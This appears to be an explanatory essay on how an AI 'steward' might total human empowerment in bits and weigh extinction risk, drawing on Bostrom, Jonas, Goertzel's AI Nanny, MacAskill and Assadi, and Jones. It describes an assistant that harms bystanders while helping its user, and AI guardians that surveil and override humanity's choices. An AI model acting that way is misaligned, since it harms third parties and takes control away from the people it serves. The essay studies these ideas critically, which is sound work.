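# Adding up human empowerment across civilization, and how much extinction should weigh in the total

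## How human empowerment is measured and added up

In research on artificial intelligence, empowerment measures how many different outcomes a person (or an animal, or a robot) can reliably bring about. It is usually expressed in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of reachable outcomes. Some researchers propose that AI systems should aim to raise people's empowerment instead of trying to work out what each person wants and then delivering it. A system with a single user needs only a way to measure that user's empowerment, but one that serves all of humanity also needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines many people's empowerment, over time and under uncertainty, into a single score for humanity's total empowerment.

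As a running example, consider a research programme that would double the number of outcomes each living person can reach but carries a small chance of ending humanity. A steward, meaning an AI system that can permit or block projects of this size and judges them by total empowerment, must decide whether to allow it. Suppose there are eight billion people who can each reach about a million outcomes, which is about 20 bits. The programme would raise each person to 21 bits. Nobody has measured these quantities, and a different starting figure would change the results below. The steward's decision depends on how its total compares one extra bit for everyone with the loss of everything, and much of that comparison is settled before anyone looks at the programme.

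### From options to bits

The measure comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005). They were looking for one quantity underlying several specific ones, such as the sugar around a bacterium, the social rank of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account. They suggested that each of these is worth having because it brings more options. Counting the available actions would measure these options poorly, since two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

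Their solution borrows from the theory of communication. Picture a person who tries to send a message to their own future self, using nothing except their choice of what to do. If the choice leaves a clear trace in what the person later perceives, they have control over their surroundings. If the same things happen whatever they do, they have none. Write A for a sequence of actions and S for what the person's senses register when the sequence ends. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits that S reveals, on average, about A. Empowerment is the largest value this quantity can take:

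empowerment = max I(A; S), over all ways of choosing the actions A.

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. It is a maximum over everything the person might do, so it measures what they could bring about rather than what they will do.

Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. If a person can reach any of k outcomes for sure, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the outcome. That uncertainty is greatest, at log₂ k bits, when the person picks among the k outcomes with equal probability. One outcome gives 0 bits, two give 1, four give 2, and 1,024 give 10.

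Unreliable options count for less. If each of two buttons produces its own outcome nine times in ten and the other button's outcome the rest of the time, together they give about 0.53 bits, roughly half the 1 bit that two perfect buttons would give. If each works only half the time, the choice of button makes no difference to the outcome, and the person has 0 bits.

Measuring empowerment still requires deciding which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues use the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. This gives one outcome if only the page is observed, but two if the reader also senses which hand moved. A finer description of the world therefore gives everyone more bits of empowerment, which matters when weighing extinction.

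A second family of measures counts attainable goals. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals, which they regard as a key part of power. They instead take a wide set of possible goals and estimate how likely the person is to attain each one, discounting for delay and allowing for human error. They then combine these estimates on a logarithmic scale. Someone who can choose among k goals and attain any of them for sure has log₂ k bits, the same as under channel capacity. The two measures differ when people make mistakes. An AI system that maximized channel capacity would offer a person as many options as it could. On the goal-based measure, a huge number of options can lower the person's power, because someone who chooses imperfectly becomes less likely to get any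 particular thing they wanted.

### From one's own options to other people's

Klyubin and colleagues had in mind an agent that maintains its own options. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the measure to a robot that maximizes the empowerment of the human beside it. The three laws are Isaac Asimov's fictional rules that robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves. A robot cannot easily interpret words like "harm" in such rules, but it can calculate empowerment using only a model of what the human can do and perceive. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximizes it would stand there without needing a specific rule about lasers.

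This framework needs no special penalty for death, because an agent that dies can no longer influence anything and its empowerment falls to zero. This is an attractive feature in a robot that guards one person for the next few seconds. But it also means that death is exactly as bad as the loss of empowerment it causes, which leads to the difficulties over extinction.

Salge and Polani call the time horizon (how many steps ahead the calculation looks) the method's central free parameter. A robot with a short horizon will stop a bullet, but if an environmental law restricts people now and benefits them decades later, it will take only the restrictions into account. They also leave aside the full multi-agent case. Their calculation fixes a whole sequence of actions at the start, so it cannot represent people who react to one another along the way.

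Empowering people is an appealing goal for much more capable AI systems because knowledge, wealth, health and influence help with almost any aim. A system that cannot tell what people want, or what their descendants will want in a thousand years, could still serve them by widening what they are able to do. It would also have a strong reason to keep them alive, since death removes nearly all of a person's options. But people want options partly in order to use them up. A system that cared only about options might prefer its users to save money and never spend it, or might try to make them want more power than they already do. The argument also leaves open whose options should count.

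A commercial product would naturally aim to raise its user's empowerment, but this can reduce other people's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built small grid worlds that each contain a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. They used a variant of the empowerment measure based on people's actual behaviour instead of the maximum over all possible behaviour. They trained the assistant to raise the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant. Depending on the conditions, the bystander was worse off in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated worlds. Nobody had told the assistant to do harm, but it moved boxes to help the user, and they ended up in the bystander's way. The simulated bystanders could not learn to avoid or resist the assistant, and the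 grid worlds are far simpler than a hospital or an office. The percentages therefore don't show how often this would happen in real life, but they do show that it can happen without unusual circumstances.

Yang and colleagues mention, but did not test, an assistant that uses a weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Extending that sum to everyone gives a total for humanity. The most developed proposals of this kind are in two papers by Heitzig and Potham, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and its 2026 successor.

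### Three combinations

Any total of human empowerment has to combine empowerment across people, over time, and across possible outcomes. Heitzig and Potham treat these as three separate choices, and their formulas penalize inequality and risk. Changing any one of the choices can change how much extinction weighs in the total, and the research programme shows by how much.

When the steward adds up empowerment across people, the weight of extinction relative to success depends on whether it takes logarithms first. If it adds up bits, the programme's success gives each person 1 bit and extinction takes away 20, so extinction is twenty times as bad as success is good. If it adds up reachable outcomes, the same success gives each person another million outcomes and the same extinction takes away the million they had, so the gain and loss are equal in size. A steward could also score humanity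 by its least empowered member, as a very strict egalitarian might. On that rule, once one living person has no options at all, the score is 0 bits, and the death of everyone else cannot lower it.

A steward's time horizon matters most when the gain is temporary. If the same discovery would arrive thirty years later without the programme, the programme's benefit is 1 bit per person for thirty years. A steward that looks no further than those thirty years compares 30 bit-years per person with a loss of 600, the same ratio of twenty to one. A steward that counts the next 3,000 years, with a constant population, compares the same 30 with a loss of about 63,000, or some 2,100 to one. But if the gain is permanent and would never have come otherwise, a longer horizon multiplies both sides equally and the ratio stays at twenty to one. Caring about the far future therefore makes a steward more cautious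 when a project only brings a gain forward, but not when the project changes the far future itself.

The treatment of uncertainty leaves the most room for disagreement. The standard method is expected value, which multiplies each outcome's score by its probability and adds the results. Under this method, the ratios above determine how much risk the steward will accept. A steward that judged every project by its worst possible outcome would block the programme even if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion, while one that judged by the median outcome would ignore any chance below one half. Both rules are coherent and can lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts, though few people would defend either for decisions about the whole species.

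### What sets extinction apart

An aggregation rule has to account for every project that puts people's lives and options at risk. Extinction differs from the ordinary cases because it kills everyone at once and leaves nobody who could recover.

A steward that adds up, at a single moment, the expected bits of empowerment of people alive today cannot distinguish between the following two dangers. In the first, each of eight billion people faces a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying. In the second, humanity as a whole faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying out. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both. The first danger will almost certainly kill close to 8,000 people, and the survivors will mourn them, perhaps forbid whatever caused the deaths, and go on. The second will almost certainly kill no one, but if extinction does happen, no one will be left to learn from it.

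The two dangers affect the total differently once the steward looks further ahead. Births and new inventions can restore the total after the first danger and even raise it higher, but after the second it stays at zero. How much this difference matters depends partly on whether the total should include people not yet born.

The same contrast holds for disasters that hurt everyone without killing them. A collapse that cut each person from 20 bits to 5 would reduce their reachable outcomes from about a million to 32. That would be a terrible loss, but eight billion people would still be alive to start rebuilding, and they could correct or replace a steward whose mistake had caused the collapse. Future recovery can therefore offset some of an ordinary loss in the total. Extinction allows no recovery, so its whole weight has to come from how the rule values what can no longer happen.

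### The zero point

A person who can bring about only one outcome, such as a prisoner with no choices, has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. A dead person also has 0 bits, because they can no longer affect what happens. A steward that sums bits therefore adds nothing to its total by keeping people alive but powerless.

The steward cannot raise its score by locking everybody in a bunker to keep them safe, because a population without choices scores no higher than an empty planet. But someone in a deep coma with no prospect of waking also adds nothing to the total, so keeping them alive does not raise the score. Most people would say that such a life still counts for something, and a measure of options leaves that out.

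Small changes in the measure can determine whether a living person's power can fall below 0. The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's proposal allows negative power when a person has very little control. Under the setting they favour, someone who has no influence over which of four equally likely outcomes will happen scores −2 bits. A steward that simply summed such scores and put the dead at 0 would record an improvement when that person died, though Heitzig and Potham do not combine people by simple addition. Their 2026 version requires every state of the world to already fulfil at least one of a person's possible goals, which prevents individual power from falling below 0.

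The position of the zero also affects how heavily extinction weighs against other changes. If the world is described more finely, so that each outcome splits into 1,024, everyone's empowerment rises from 20 bits to 30. The research programme still adds exactly 1 bit per person, because it still doubles the number of outcomes each person can choose between, but the loss from extinction is now thirty times the programme's gain instead of twenty. A fixed bonus for being alive has a similar effect. Adding 20 bits per living person to the original 20 makes the ratio forty to one, and the coma patient then counts for something. The size of that bonus can't be derived from the theory of communication, because it is a judgement about what bare survival is worth in units of choice.

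The calculation so far treats the dead as having one outcome, the one that happens without them. It would be just as natural to say that they can bring about none, but the result is drastic because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A single death would then make the sum of everyone's bits minus infinity. Even if a steward used this score only for the death of the whole species, any chance of extinction, however small, would make the expected total minus infinity.

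## The view that survival outweighs everything else

Some philosophers and futurists hold that humanity's survival should take precedence over almost any other benefit, and a few hold that no benefit could justify risking it. They start from the fact that people must exist to have knowledge, wealth, freedom or anything else they might come to want.

They add that nobody can correct an extinction. If a steward wrongly refuses the research programme, people lose its benefits while the refusal stands, but they can gather evidence and reverse it. *Unpicking Extinction*, an overview of the debate on an online forum, describes this in terms of option value, the worth of being able to choose later with better knowledge, but doubts how much option value adds.

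The first of these arguments proves less than it seems to. Everything a person will ever enjoy depends on staying alive, yet people accept a small risk of death when they cross a busy road to get to dinner. The argument about correction is stronger, but it favours waiting only where waiting keeps the choice open, and turning an option down may sometimes be as permanent as taking it. The view therefore depends mostly on a third claim, that the future at stake is enormous.

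### A small risk against a long delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) put numbers on that claim by considering the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. If a civilization used each star to power computers running 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating one human mind took 10¹⁷ operations per second, the region could support about 10³⁸ human lives per century. If only biological humans count, with ten billion around an average star, it could support 10²³ people at any one time. Even on this lower estimate, each second of delay in settling the region loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

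Bostrom concluded that this argument favors reducing extinction risk over haste, because extinction would lose the entire future and a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that people can realistically influence last for years or decades. He calculated that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

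The arithmetic is short. Suppose the future lasts T years and each year is worth the same. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of the total, and an added extinction probability p loses, on average, a fraction p. The two losses are equal when

p = d/T.

If T is one billion years and p is 0.01, d is 10 million years. Population size cancels out because delay and extinction take away the same number of people per year. A reader who finds 10³⁸ lives implausible can therefore still accept the comparison, provided the future is long.

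The size of the future population matters when comparing a reduction in extinction risk with benefits to people alive now. Bostrom used a more modest population estimate for this comparison in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, there will be at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Reducing extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

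The same reasoning applies to a steward that adds up bits. If the research programme only brings its discovery forward by thirty years, its benefit stays at 30 bit-years per person, while extinction would remove about 21 billion over a billion years. The break-even risk, the highest probability of extinction at which a rule still accepts a project, is therefore about one in 700 million.

Bostrom's result depends on value adding up across people and on the distant future counting nearly as much as the present. He allows some discounting for time, but if each year is otherwise worth the same, the result holds only when the discount is small. If value counted for 1 per cent less each year, a one-year delay would lose about as much value as a one-percentage-point increase in risk.

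He also considered a view on which only the interests of existing people matter. Extinction would then cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion lives of the time, a loss he placed in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. If people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies, preventing extinction matters more, but so does speed, because those who die of old age before then would miss the benefits. His strongest conclusion therefore holds only for a steward that counts future people.

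Bostrom drew a rule from these arguments that he called maxipok. It says to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. A steward that sums bits has its own reason to accept this wider definition, since people without choices add nothing to its total.

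### Jonas's refusal to bet

Bostrom's argument is a calculation, so different numbers could change its result. The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar position without calculating. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that humanity's power to change the world is growing while its power to foresee the results is shrinking. Small decisions contribute to a shared technological practice whose remote effects nobody can predict from past experience. If he is right, the probabilities in an expected-value calculation are least reliable where the stakes are highest.

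He concludes that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become a stake "in the hazards of action", as quoted in *Technology, Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books. This rules out any such bet, however good the odds or large the prize.

Jonas's principle protects humanity's "essence" as well as its existence. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, restates the principle as a duty to act so that the effects of what we do are compatible with the permanence of "true life on earth". Jonas would presumably not have been satisfied with a species kept alive in a cage. But the two aims can conflict, because an institution might secure humanity's existence by methods that endanger its essence. The rule also gives no clear instruction when every available choice, including doing nothing, puts humanity's existence at some risk.

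### How strong the priority is

People who say that survival comes first can mean that extinction has a very large but finite weight, that it has an infinite weight, or that survival has strict priority. Under strict priority, a steward compares the chances of survival first and uses everything else only to break ties.

To see how a finite weight works, take the version of the research programme whose gain is permanent, and suppose that refusing it carries no risk. Write G for the gain if it succeeds, L for the loss from extinction, and w for an extra weight that the steward places on extinction. The steward accepts an extinction probability p as long as (1 − p)G is greater than pwL, so the break-even risk is

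p* = G / (G + wL).

With a gain of 1 bit per person, a loss of 20 and no extra weight, p* is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. If extinction counts a million times as heavily, p* falls to about one in 20 million. But it never reaches zero, and it rises with the gain, so a project worth a thousand times as much would be acceptable at a risk of about one in 20,000. A finite weight can make a steward extremely cautious, but the steward will still accept a small enough risk. Bostrom's 2003 argument gives extinction a finite weight. Although his maxim is "Minimize existential risk!", he values one percentage point of risk at 10 million years of delay.

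An infinite weight makes p* exactly zero, just as scoring extinction at minus infinity does. But refusing the project also scores minus infinity, because humanity faces some background risk, a yearly chance of extinction from asteroids, wars and other causes, whether or not the project goes ahead. A world with a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction and a world with a nine-in-ten chance both score minus infinity, so the steward can't rank them. Taken literally, an infinite weight rules out every added risk only if refusal is perfectly safe, and otherwise it doesn't settle the choice. The natural fix is to compare the probabilities of the infinite loss before anything else, but that turns the rule into strict priority.

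Strict priority can distinguish between these two worlds. It also forbids any net increase in the risk of extinction, however large the gain. If a project would give each person a million more bits but add a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, the steward must refuse it. Refusing very large gains because they add a very small risk is the purest form of freezing. The rule would still permit a hazardous project that removed more extinction risk than it created.

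If survival takes strict priority, empowerment almost stops mattering. It only breaks ties, and exact ties are rare because decisions about large projects nearly always change the probability of survival slightly. The rule would also require cutting everyone's empowerment from 20 bits to 1, leaving each person with two reachable outcomes, if that raised the probability of survival by one in a trillion.

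A steward could soften the rule by ignoring differences in extinction risk smaller than, say, one in a million. But a million successive projects, each adding just under that much risk, would leave humanity with about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. Strict priority also needs a date at which to measure survival, because if a small risk recurs every year and never declines, the chance of surviving forever is zero whatever the steward chooses, and all options tie on survival.

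### Guardians and surveillance

If a steward's main task is to keep humanity alive, blocking its own list of dangerous projects may not be enough, because other people can still undertake them. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a limited AI guardian as a remedy. He argued that nobody can practicably halt technological progress, and that as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with fewer resources, while human institutions will become less able to watch for this. He also thought a limited guardian would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI system that would reliably turn out well.

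His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its mission and helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI system. By then, people should better understand what sort of successor they want.

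Goertzel calls the idea of the Nanny "odious" but defends it, as he would government, as something offensive that human nature makes necessary. He acknowledges that installing it would require either unprecedented cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party imposing it on everybody else. He also accepts that nobody could specify its goals precisely and that it might misinterpret even its instruction to stay open to the possibility of misinterpretation. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that someone might discover a fatal flaw shortly after activation, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

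According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making such a guardian safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a more powerful AI safe. This weakens Goertzel's case considerably, because he recommends the Nanny as the easier of the two to build.

The 200-year limit shows that Goertzel is far from giving survival strict priority. He assumes that a permanent or very long halt to new technology would be undesirable. His later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), considers both a guardian that delays the arrival of vastly superhuman AI and one that prevents it forever. A guardian that gave survival strict priority would have to stay in charge unless its successor offered at least as good a chance of survival, however much people stood to gain from the change.

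Bostrom explored a related answer in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. If almost anyone could use such a technology to cause mass destruction, protection might require policing that can stop nearly every attempt and global governance strong enough to hold states to the same rules. In his extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers monitor the recordings. Bostrom acknowledged that such surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life. He concluded that the possibility of a black ball is a reason in favour of such surveillance, but not that the world should build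 it.

Measures that reduce one existential risk can increase another. Maxipok counts an inescapable world tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so a surveillance system that lowered the risk of an engineered plague by one percentage point but raised the risk of inescapable tyranny by two would fail its test. A steward concerned only with human survival would still approve the system.

### Futures between acceptable and lost

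Maxipok is harder to apply to a government that makes life somewhat worse forever than to a tyranny that destroys nearly all of humanity's potential. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine that small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making civilization 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

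They split the effect of any such choice into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with b marking the baseline and x the action:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first part comes from changing the odds of catastrophe, and the second from improving or worsening the futures in which it is avoided. If the baseline future has a value of 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 through the first part and subtracts 1 × 5 = 5 through the second, for a net loss of 4. Under maxipok, the government is still the right choice because only the first part counts.

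On the bit scale, 5 per cent of 20 bits is 1 bit, so this would be a government under which each person could bring about half as many outcomes as before. If the steward's total were used as the measure of the future's value, removing the 1 per cent risk would be worth giving up as much as 0.2 bits per person, or about 13 per cent of the outcomes each person can reach. This is consistent with Bostrom's comparison between risk and delay, because a delay of a few decades is tiny beside a billion years, while a permanent loss of 5 per cent grows with the length of the future, as the loss from extinction does.

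MacAskill and Assadi argue that exclusive attention to existential risk makes sense only if futures are dichotomous, with nearly all of them either close to worthless or close to some very high value. Bostrom suggested one reason they might be: many sufficiently good civilizations would drift towards the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care. They add that rival groups could divide the galaxies between them, and if some used their share well and others badly, the total value could fall anywhere between nothing and the best possible.

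Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of anything short of catastrophe fade over the long run, so only survival makes a lasting difference. MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since they can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals. They think some arrangement is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. They offer no measurement to support this judgement about an unprecedented technology, but their objection requires only a realistic chance of lasting change.

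Readers of *Against Maxipok*, the shorter version of the argument that MacAskill and Assadi posted on a forum, defended Bostrom. One commenter objected that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so a single failure cannot refute it, and it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. The same commenter proposed a weaker dichotomy, in which most of the permanent arrangements that would move humanity away from the best futures might leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise attainable, and would then count as existential catastrophes themselves. Another commenter thought that if a vast number of groups divided the universe, their differences would average out, so the overall result would be hard to influence and the main task would be to survive until the division.

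Maxipok is reasonable as a rule of thumb for people with limited time and information, but defending it this way gives up strict priority, which allows no exceptions. The weaker dichotomy would make maxipok defensible in many cases by classing most bad permanent arrangements as catastrophes. It does not justify a steward that gives strict priority to biological survival alone, and it does not resolve the 5 per cent case.

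A steward that measures empowerment in bits has some reason to accept dichotomy, the view that futures are either lost or acceptable, because the logarithm shrinks the differences between futures in which people survive. People with a thousand times today's options would score 30 bits, compared with 20 today and 0 for extinction. But a lasting tyranny might leave people with 2 bits or with 12, and population sizes could differ by far more than these scores do, so some futures could fall between lost and acceptable.

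A more practical defence is that survival is an easier goal to agree on. Another commenter noted that China, Russia and the United States might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. A steward whose authority rested on such an agreement would have a reason to put survival first, even if it calculated that making every later year 5 per cent better was worth an extra percentage point of extinction risk.

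## The view that extinction is a large but finite loss

A steward that gives survival no special priority can count extinction as the loss of all the empowerment that people have or would have had. That loss is enormous but finite, so a large enough gain can outweigh a small enough chance of extinction. Policymakers already put finite prices on deaths when they decide how much to spend on safety, and economists have extended the method to the whole species. The method allows almost no risk or almost any, depending on details of the formula that can look minor.

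### The break-even risk for a sum of bits

Suppose everyone has E bits, and a project would permanently give each person d more but carries a probability p of extinction. With no extra weight on extinction, the earlier formula for the break-even risk has a gain of d and a loss of E, so the steward should accept when

p < d / (E + d).

As before, population size and the length of the future cancel out if everyone gains equally and the gain starts immediately and lasts as long as humanity does.

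If each person can reach about a billion outcomes, each has about 30 bits of empowerment. Under a plain sum of bits, doubling everyone's options would justify an extinction risk of up to 1/31, or 3.2 per cent. A thousandfold increase, which adds about 10 bits, would justify a risk of up to 10/40, or 25 per cent. Even a 1 per cent increase would justify a risk of about 1 in 2,100. A plain sum therefore doesn't rule out every project that carries some risk of extinction. It also sets no limit short of certainty on the risk it allows, since a project that gave each person 270 more bits would be acceptable at a risk of 90 per cent.

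Few real projects permanently benefit everyone. If a project gives 10 bits to only 1,000 of eight billion people, it adds 10,000 bits to a total of 240 billion, and the break-even risk falls to about 4 in 100 million. The steward would refuse the project if it carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. That refusal is easy to defend, because the risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths to benefit 1,000 people.

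Delay has a similar effect. Over a horizon of 1,000 years with a constant population, a doubling that arrives only after 900 years adds 100 bit-years per person to a baseline of 30,000, which justifies an extinction risk of 0.33 per cent. A doubling that comes immediately but lasts only 50 years justifies about half that risk.

The break-even risk also falls as people become more powerful. At 100 bits, a doubling justifies only a 1 per cent risk of extinction, because it still adds 1 bit while more would be lost to extinction.

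### Repeated bets

A steward that adds up reachable outcomes instead of bits accepts far more extinction risk. Doubling everyone's outcomes then doubles the total, so the steward would accept any risk below 50 per cent to achieve it. For a thousandfold increase, the limit is 99.9 per cent.

Suppose this steward is offered twenty bets in a row, each with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the number of outcomes people can reach and a 49 per cent chance of extinction. Each bet multiplies the expected number of outcomes by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so the steward accepts all twenty, which together raise the expected number by 49 per cent. But the chance that humanity survives them all is 0.51²⁰, or about 1 in 700,000, so extinction is almost certain. The expected number rises only because, if humanity does survive, people can reach about a million times as many outcomes as before.

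Adding up bits slows this process down. When people have 30 bits, the first doubling breaks even at a survival chance of 30/31, the second at 31/32, the third at 32/33, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of surviving k break-even doublings is

E / (E + k).

The chance of survival is 30/60, or 50 per cent, after 30 doublings and 10 per cent after 270. An economy growing by 2 per cent a year doubles roughly every 35 years, and at that pace the first 30 doublings would take about a thousand years. Halving every risk would raise the chance of survival after 30 doublings to about 71 per cent, but that chance would still fall towards zero as the doublings continued.

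Ten doublings, each taken at its break-even risk, leave a survival chance of 30/40, the same as a single thousandfold increase taken at its own break-even risk, so the danger does not come from splitting a large gamble into small ones. The steward rates an even chance of 60 bits or extinction as highly as a guaranteed 30 bits. Anyone who finds that too reckless has to give extinction extra weight or let further gains count for less as people's power grows.

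### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economists have studied the second remedy in detail, using consumption (what people can buy and use) in place of options. Jones developed the best-known model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to study how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth from AI. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

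In the first version of the model, a planner decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI system. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk δ. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). The model simplifies the mathematics by having all the growth and risk happen immediately, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever.

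Each further year brings growth of g but also a chance δ of losing everything. The planner should continue until

v(c) = g / δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. A typical figure of $10 million for someone with 40 years left comes to $250,000 per year of life. Consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

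He assumes growth of 10 per cent a year, against the 2 per cent that the United States has averaged over the past 150 years. He tries yearly extinction risks of 1 and 2 per cent, which he describes as made-up figures chosen to illustrate the trade-off.

Suppose first that people's well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. This takes 40 years and makes people 55 times as rich, and the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. The planner's choice therefore depends on whether the true risk is nearer to 1 or 2 per cent, which nobody knows.

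The results also depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1 (the logarithmic case), a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the accumulated risk is about 4 per cent. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, when the accumulated risk is about 2 per cent.

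When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit. If death scores 0 and life today scores 6, then with γ = 2 even infinite consumption scores only 7. In this simple setting, no amount of wealth could justify a one-off extinction risk above 1 in 7 (the risk cap). Logarithmic well-being has no upper limit, so a planner who expected infinite consumption would accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing. A plain sum of bits is also logarithmic, so it has the same flaw.

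### Why Jones's zero point is different

Jones's logarithmic planner and a steward that sums bits both value every doubling equally, but the planner accepts much more risk. It would accept a one-off extinction risk of about 10 per cent to double consumption, while the steward would accept 3.2 per cent to double options at 30 bits.

The difference comes from how far each scale places life today above death. Jones also scores death as 0, but he sets the score of life today to match what people will pay for safety. On his logarithmic scale, life today is about 8.7 doublings above death, compared with 30 on the steward's bit scale. His scale reaches zero at a consumption of roughly $100 a year, so it would score a poorer life as worse than no life. On the bit scale, zero means having only one reachable outcome, regardless of people's preferences.

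Jones's method has an advantage here because his zero reflects trade-offs that people actually make. A steward could calibrate bits in the same way if it knew what risk of death people would accept for twice as many options. But choices about small personal risks may be a poor guide to what people would accept for the whole species, and using the logarithmic formula for a 55-fold increase in wealth means extrapolating far beyond those choices.

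### Longer lives

Jones's second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The planner also discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which this planner would adopt the AI.

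| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For planners with γ of 2 or 3, infinite consumption is barely better than fast growth, but a lower death rate greatly raises the extinction risk they would accept, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. With discounting and deaths at 1 per cent each, the planner values each year 2 per cent less than the one before, and the whole future is worth 50 full years. If the death rate halves, the decline is 1.5 per cent a year and the future is worth about 67. Since 50 is three quarters of 67, the longer lives alone justify a risk of about 25 per cent.

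This result does not necessarily carry over to a steward that sums bits. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population doubles. A planner who did not discount the future would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent to achieve this, and so would the steward, because it would be summing bits over twice as many people. But if births fell and the population stayed constant, the sum of bits would not rise, even though most people would consider a second century of healthy life a great gain.

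People would also disagree about which row of the table to use. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. He adds that poorer countries may be more willing than rich ones to gamble, because extra income is worth more to them. A steward that used one value of γ for everybody would settle this disagreement for them.

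### Future generations

Jones's totals include everyone who will ever live, but the second version gives later years less weight. With γ = 2, the 7.1 per cent limit for infinite consumption is 1/7 times 1/2. The 1/7 is the gain from 6 to 7 as a share of what is at stake. The other fraction is 1/2 because ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that gain anyway. If the combined rate of discounting and deaths fell from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the 1/2 would become 1/21 and the limit would be 0.7 per cent. With no discounting, the limit is zero. This agrees with Bostrom's 2003 argument, since it is not worth risking an endless future for an AI system that only brings forward what growth would have achieved.

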